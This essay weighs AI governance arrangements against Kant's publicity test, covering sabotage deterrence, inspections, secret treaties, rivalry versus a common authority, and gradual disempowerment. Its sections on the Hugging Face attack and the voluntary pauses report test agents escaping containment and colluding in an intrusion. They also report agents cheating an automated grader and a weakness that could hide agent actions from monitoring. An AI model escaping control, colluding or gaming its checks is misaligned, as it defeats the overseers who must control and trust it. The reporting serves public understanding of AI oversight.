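*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states should threaten sabotage openly. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state aggressively tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. Rivals might begin by spying and secretly spoiling training runs, then launch cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's nuclear stand-off. It recommends that states make clear to one another how such a conflict would escalate and build data centres far from cities.

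Kant's affirmative formula, at least as he explains it, does not support this strategy. Deterrence does need publicity, as the formula requires, because a threat deters nobody who hasn't heard of it. But a gang that demands protection money has to make its threats known too. Kant's reason for the formula is that some policies work only "by dispelling all mistrust" (8:386), whereas deterrence works by making the other side afraid.

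Under the negative formula, the result depends on how rivals respond. In Kant's example, weaker states threaten a stronger neighbour, and announcing the threat provokes that neighbour. If two states are about equally strong and can both hide very little, each might take the other's threat seriously and hold back, in which case the plan would pass the test. But if one of them can put its data centres under a mountain, as Iran did with its Fordow enrichment plant, the threat may only lead it to hide its work and speed up.

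The strategy has two advantages over the pre-emptive attack Kant discusses. States would threaten a particular kind of project rather than punish a neighbour merely for being powerful. They would also accept that others may make the same threat against them, which brings the strategy closer to Kant's idea of legal equality. Its weakness is that nobody can say exactly when an ordinary AI project becomes a bid for domination, which leaves each government free to attribute evil aims to its rival, as Kant feared.

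Passing the publicity test would not show that the strategy is just. A state that could destroy other countries' data centres without fear of retaliation could announce the same threat, and it would pass simply because nobody could fight back. The open threat is still better than covert sabotage, because other states can object to its terms and negotiate a limit before anyone attacks. Secret attacks on training runs can pass only as details of the announced policy, and even then the attacker judges its own case.

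### Confidential inspections

An AI inspectorate would need to keep some of its findings secret. If it published a laboratory's training methods, other companies could copy them, and if it published how a model had helped a tester design a pathogen, terrorists could follow the same steps. A rule of confidentiality easily passes Kant's negative test. It also satisfies his affirmative formula as he intended, since states will let inspectors in only if they know about the rule and trust it.

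Using inspections for another purpose, such as spying, fails the test, because no state would admit inspectors if a government announced that it put spies among them. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Even unproven suspicions damage inspections. In June 2025 Iranian officials accused the IAEA of passing information to Israel, and after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency.

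Inspectors also should not keep their verdicts confidential. If an inspectorate agreed to hide a powerful member's breach to keep that member in the treaty, it could not announce this practice, because weaker members would see that the rules bound only them. Inspectors can publish whether a state has kept the agreement and leave out the technical evidence, which they could show to a smaller panel of experts from several countries.

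### Secret reservations and secret pacts

The first rule in Kant's essay is that a peace treaty is invalid if it secretly reserves "issues for a future war" (8:343). Such a treaty is only a cease-fire between sides that are too exhausted to go on fighting and mean to start again at the first good opportunity. Later he complains that states also word treaties so that they can interpret them to their own advantage (8:385).

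A government might sign a ban on large AI training runs while keeping a hidden cluster of chips in case the ban collapses. It could not tell the other signatories about the cluster without destroying the agreement, so this secret plan fails Kant's test. An open exit clause, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, is different because everyone who signs knows about it. The difference may be hard to see in practice, because a state can give its hidden cluster an innocent purpose, such as weather forecasting, and half believe that itself.

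A secret pact between the leading AI powers would be worse if it affected the rest of the world. Suppose Washington and Beijing privately agreed to divide the market for advanced AI and keep every other country from building its own. Once the other countries learned of the pact, they could pool their resources, and those that make essential parts for chips could refuse to supply the two powers. The pact fails the publicity test for much the same reason as Kant's example of annexing a small state. But if both powers already had everything they needed, they might be able to publish the pact without trouble, and the problem of superior power would return.

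The two governments have announced their dialogue on AI, and Kant's test lets them keep what their officials say there confidential as long as they publish any commitments that affect others. President Wilson's 1918 demand for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" went further than the test requires. The UN Charter is closer to Kant's test, since members must register their treaties so that the UN can publish them, and a state can't rely on an unregistered treaty before any UN body.

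Secret promises can also be fragile. Congress did not know of Roosevelt's wartime promises to Churchill on atomic energy when it passed the McMahon Act. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored it, later told Churchill that there would have been no act if he had seen their agreement.

The Cuban missile crisis is a harder case for Kant. In October 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba, and President Kennedy privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey within months. His officials hid this promise from the public and most of their allies for more than twenty years, because they feared the allies would think America had sacrificed their defence for its own. Opposition might have defeated the bargain if Kennedy had announced it, yet it may have helped prevent a nuclear war. Luban's condition could excuse the secret bargain if the allies would have had only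 injured pride and no just complaint. The missiles in Turkey were obsolete and submarines were due to replace them, which suggests that the allies lost little. But Turkey never had a chance to judge this for itself, and a government hiding an AI agreement from its allies would probably be just as confident that they had no just complaint.

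## Is rivalry among states safer for freedom than common control of AI?

A power so strong that it has nothing to hide could arise without any treaty. Kant writes that every state, or its leader, would like to secure lasting peace by ruling the whole world (8:367), so a government that seeks AI supremacy may sincerely want peace. In the late 1940s, while only America had the atomic bomb, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. He later became a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons.

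Kant's objection to a world state applies to one state's AI supremacy at least as directly as to a treaty body. A country that used superintelligence to disarm all the others and give them orders would be a universal monarchy on both Kleingeld's reading and Fang's. A treaty body that limited training runs would not be one on either reading, unless it grew into a government. Its members would also have agreed to join, whereas people outside the dominant country would have had no say in being ruled by it.

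Kant did not expect any state to succeed in ruling the world, because he thought nature keeps peoples apart through differences of language and religion. These differences would hinder a ruler with advanced AI much less. Software could translate his orders, and he would not need local officials who shared his subjects' faith.

A lead in AI does not guarantee supremacy, though. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not rule the world. It had few bombs and could not have occupied the Soviet Union, and most Americans did not want another war. A lead in AI would give someone a decisive strategic advantage only if AI removed obstacles like these.

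### Three futures

If several countries and companies come close to building superintelligence, one of them might win the race, the rivals might stay roughly level for decades, or states might set up a common authority that limits what anyone may build. Any of these futures could end in despotism or in a disaster such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or the loss of human control over AI.

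| Future | A route to despotism | A route to disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One state or firm wins | The winner rules people who cannot remove it, and its leader no longer needs support at home | Developers skip safety tests to get there first, or a frightened rival attacks them |
| Rivals stay in balance | Governments use the rivalry to justify emergency powers, and replace the people they depended on with AI | One of many projects has an accident, or two states misread each other in a crisis |
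| A common authority holds limits | Its officials or strongest members extend its powers, and nobody outside can stop them | A secret project evades the limits, or one mistaken rule applies everywhere |

The danger of disaster would not end when somebody won, since a hidden fault in the winner's AI could do damage everywhere.

A balance of power depends on governments having time to think during a crisis. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the Cuban missile crisis happening ten times faster, so that it lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have taken a course "filled with far more risks". AI advisers might help leaders think faster, but each side would have to worry about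 what the other side's AI was doing.

An AI balance may also be less stable than the nuclear one. A country with 2,000 warheads cannot safely attack a country with 200, so its lead gains it little. A lead in AI could grow, because better AI helps build still better AI. People who prefer rivalry usually have a lasting balance in mind, but they should also consider the chance that one state wins.

A common authority can fail by being too weak as well as too powerful. If one member cheated undetected while the others slowed their AI development, the cheater might win the race.

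### Do rulers still need their people?

Kant's main reason for thinking that rivalry protects freedom is that a ruler with rivals needs wealth, and wealth depends on subjects who are free to work and trade. His own country, Prussia, offers a good example. When Louis XIV of France outlawed Protestant worship in 1685, the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia, whose lands were short of skilled workers, invited French Protestants to settle there with tax exemptions and freedom to worship. About 20,000 came, including weavers and other craftsmen.

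Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could end this kind of dependence. In their account, people keep institutions working for them deliberately, when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also without trying, because a state needs their taxes, their labour and their service as soldiers or police. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may matter more, and that we underestimate it because no state has ever been without it.

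States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and can often afford to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, every government could end up in that position. Governments could also use AI to replace soldiers who might refuse orders.

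Nobody has to plan this. A ministry replaces its clerks because software is cheaper, a company replaces its managers because its competitors have, and those who refuse fall behind. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means.

Kulveit and colleagues list competition between states as one of the main pressures to hand power to AI. A country that relies on people for its defence or economic planning may lose ground to one that relies more on AI. Kant expected rivalry to give rulers a reason to free their subjects, but on this argument it would encourage them to use AI instead of people. The ruler of Brandenburg would have had little economic reason to welcome the French weavers if he had owned machines that made better cloth.

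One objection is that institutions can correct one another. A government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income, for example. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this only shifts the problem, since people who had lost their economic power over the state would now depend on it for their living. They add that institutions can corrupt each other just as easily, as when the tobacco industry used its money to influence laws and public attitudes. This is a good argument against relying on any single remedy, but it doesn't show that a combination would fail. Citizens who owned shares in the AI economy would be harder to control than those who received an allowance, although a government with robot police could confiscate the shares.

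Another objection is that people can keep their rights after they stop being useful. Pensioners in rich democracies no longer work, yet governments spend a great deal on them because they vote. This is encouraging, but pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old. No society has yet tried to protect the rights of a whole population that its government did not need.

The comparison with oil states is also disputed. In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian over time. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the effect appeared only from the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies. Norway was already a secure democracy when companies found oil off its coast in 1969, and it still is one. So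 a government's loss of dependence on its citizens may threaten established democracies less than people who don't yet have democracy.

Partial automation could strengthen workers for a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model in which wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before AI can do everything. If political influence followed the same path, people would have the most bargaining power shortly before they lost it. That would be the best time to secure stronger rights, but people whose wages were rising might see no need to.

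A ruler who needs his people does not always treat them better. Nearly three million people had left East Germany by 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall, largely to stop the loss of workers. A government that did not need their labor might have let them leave.

Rivalry also protects freedom in ways that do not depend on labour. People can see how others live abroad, read what their own government forbids and sometimes escape. When the French government closed the Protestant academy where Pierre Bayle taught philosophy, he moved to Rotterdam and went on writing. A world with several independent states could still offer such refuge, as long as one of them accepted refugees for reasons other than profit.

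A common authority would not restore rulers' dependence on their people. It could delay the loss of that dependence if it held back AI that can replace workers. But limits on training alone, such as those in MIRI's draft treaty, would still let governments use the models they already had.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, on cybersecurity problems that were sometimes impossible to solve. According to The Standard's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack, says report*, two of the company's models escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online library for AI software. The agents set up a forum to exchange ideas, and one that called itself PHASEONE gave the others hundreds of instructions. Investigators counted 688 agents that joined the attack.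 Many wrote that it was not part of their test, but nearly all of them still joined.

Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on the tests, and that the attack was part of their effort to learn how to fool the automated system that graded them. The three investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, had too much data to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They could not be confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

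The attack shows that a leading company can lose control of its agents even when no government or criminal intends harm. According to The Standard, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have reported similar escapes, so the problem isn't limited to one company or country. But the attack does not show that rivalry caused the loss of control. Competition may have left OpenAI less time for precautions, but a single worldwide project could also have tested agents in a badly sealed environment.

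Opinions differ on how close this came to something worse. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is an experienced researcher's impression, and nobody has a way to measure how close it came.

The aftermath also gives some support to a plural order. The victim was a separate company, and the investigators did not work for OpenAI. If one authority had run the agents, owned the library and employed the investigators, the public might have learned much less.

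### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cites the attack as one of two reasons to slow AI development. He fears that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His other reason is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He does not want companies to stop training models.

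The call shows that the head of a leading company thinks competition is moving too fast for safety work to keep up, and that his company can't solve this alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed the call but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Agreement among company heads is weak evidence that their companies will slow down. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the reputation of Anthropic, which was preparing to go public.

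His plan would slow the rivalry without ending it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. China would have to accept common limits while America kept its lead, which is hard to reconcile with Kant's idea that nobody may bind others by a law that does not bind him in the same way.

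The American and Chinese governments, which mattered most, did not welcome the call. The commentator Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Both reactions fit Kant's account of a state of nature, in which each side judges the other's proposals for itself. Agreement may still be possible, since the two governments announced their dialogue on AI the same month.

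Amodei defends competition as well. He argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top", because recruits prefer it for its safety practices, which pushes other companies to copy them. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators supports this view. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company trying to lead on safety by building the most advanced AI also pushes its rivals to build faster. He adds that companies, to protect their trade secrets, have not given evaluators the full access they promised. Competition may therefore spread mainly the safety practices that burden companies least.

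### The voluntary pauses

OpenAI slowed some research after the July attack. In September it paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

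OpenAI's pause shows that a company can stop dangerous work without an order from any world authority. But the pause lasted less than a month, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if stopping for a year meant falling behind.

OpenAI also decided for itself when to start again. In a review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. An inspectorate with the right to check them would have been useful here, even without the power to stop the training.

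### The case for many centres of power

At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected "centralized control" of AI by international bodies (Axios, 2025). In New Delhi the following February, he gave as a reason that AI governance must serve the needs of particular people and so "must be local" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

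This argument is good for schools, hospitals and most other uses of AI. A rule on medical software that suits Norway may be useless in a district of India with few doctors, and a world office would be slow to notice. The argument is weaker for an engineered virus or agents that break into foreign computers, because local rules can't stop harm that starts elsewhere. The administration partly accepts this. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but open to working with allies on some threats to national security, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

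In his speech to the Security Council, Kratsios also wanted American AI to become the global benchmark and offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure (CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*). A supporter went further, summarising the speech as saying that the United States would lead in AI "in perpetuity" (Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*).

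Selling technology is very different from conquest, and customers can look for another supplier. But a country whose hospitals and ministries run on American AI would be in trouble if Washington switched it off, as happened to Anthropic's customers for 18 days in June 2026. According to the United Nations transcript of the same debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister expressed a different fear of centralised power, asking for a global framework because a handful of countries and firms hold "such immense power over the rest of the world".

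Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir, warns more broadly against world government. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he said that people discussing threats to human survival should also count the risk of a totalitarian one-world state. He thinks world government has become the default political answer to the other threats. He described this in Christian terms as a choice between Armageddon and the Antichrist, a tyrant who gains power by promising to keep people safe from catastrophe.

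Thiel is right that fear can lead people to hand over power, and that leaders who promise safety have a motive to exaggerate the danger. But a national government can gain power in the same way by telling its citizens that it must win the AI race before an enemy does. Douthat asked Thiel whether the surveillance and military technology he invests in would be useful to such a tyrant, and Thiel denied that he was helping one. Even without a world government, one country could use such tools to dominate others.

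The best case for keeping power divided among states is that independent projects can notice one another's mistakes, people can flee from one state to another, and no one can control the whole world by capturing a single office. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties, which would make it harder for any one party to dominate. But wider access would also give more people the means to cause a disaster, the problem Bostrom describes in his vulnerable world hypothesis. Companies and governments that are ahead also have little reason to give up their lead, so a lasting balance might itself need common rules.

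### Weighing disaster against despotism

Suppose, with invented figures, that over the next ten years continued rivalry has a 10% chance of ending in disaster and a 5% chance of ending with one power dominating everyone. Suppose also that a common authority has a 4% chance of disaster and an 8% chance of becoming despotic. Rivalry then goes badly wrong in 15% of cases and the authority in 12%, so the authority looks safer. Rivalry would look safer if the authority's chance of despotism were above 11%, and nobody can estimate that chance accurately enough to know whether it is.

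These totals treat disaster and despotism as equally bad. With the original figures, rivalry is better if a despotism is more than twice as bad as a disaster. Someone might believe this if the disaster were a severe cyberattack from which people would recover and the despotism lasted for centuries. If the disaster would kill everyone, and a permanent despotism counted as half as bad, the authority would still be the better choice with a 12% chance of despotism (a score of 10 against 12.5 for rivalry). Kant would not decide the question by such sums, since a lower risk does not entitle anyone to force states to join.

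The comparison also depends on how long the arrangements last. Suppose that after ten years engineers have learned to build AI safely, so neither arrangement risks disaster any longer. Rivalry still has a 5% chance of ending in domination in each later decade, and the authority still has an 8% chance of becoming despotic.

| Arrangement | Chance of disaster or despotism in 10 years | Chance in 50 years |
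|---|---|---|
| Rivalry throughout | 15% | 31% |
| An authority that never ends | 12% | 37% |
| An authority for ten years, then rivalry | 12% | 28% |

The permanent authority is safer than rivalry for the first decade but more dangerous over fifty years, because it keeps its power after the reason for that power has gone. The temporary authority does best, but only if it really ends and the rivals do not resume the race recklessly. If engineers still had not learned to build AI safely after ten years, ending the authority could be a mistake.

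Whether a despotism can be reversed can matter even more. Suppose that, in the less favourable case, where the authority has a 12% chance of becoming despotic, its members could end half of those despotisms within a few years because they had kept their own armies, courts and chips. Nobody could overthrow a state that had won a decisive advantage. If a short despotism counts as half as bad as a lasting one, the authority scores 13 against 15 for rivalry, where lower is better. Members might be able to overthrow an inspectorate that became despotic, but they could no more overthrow an authority that held the only superintelligence than they could a victorious state.
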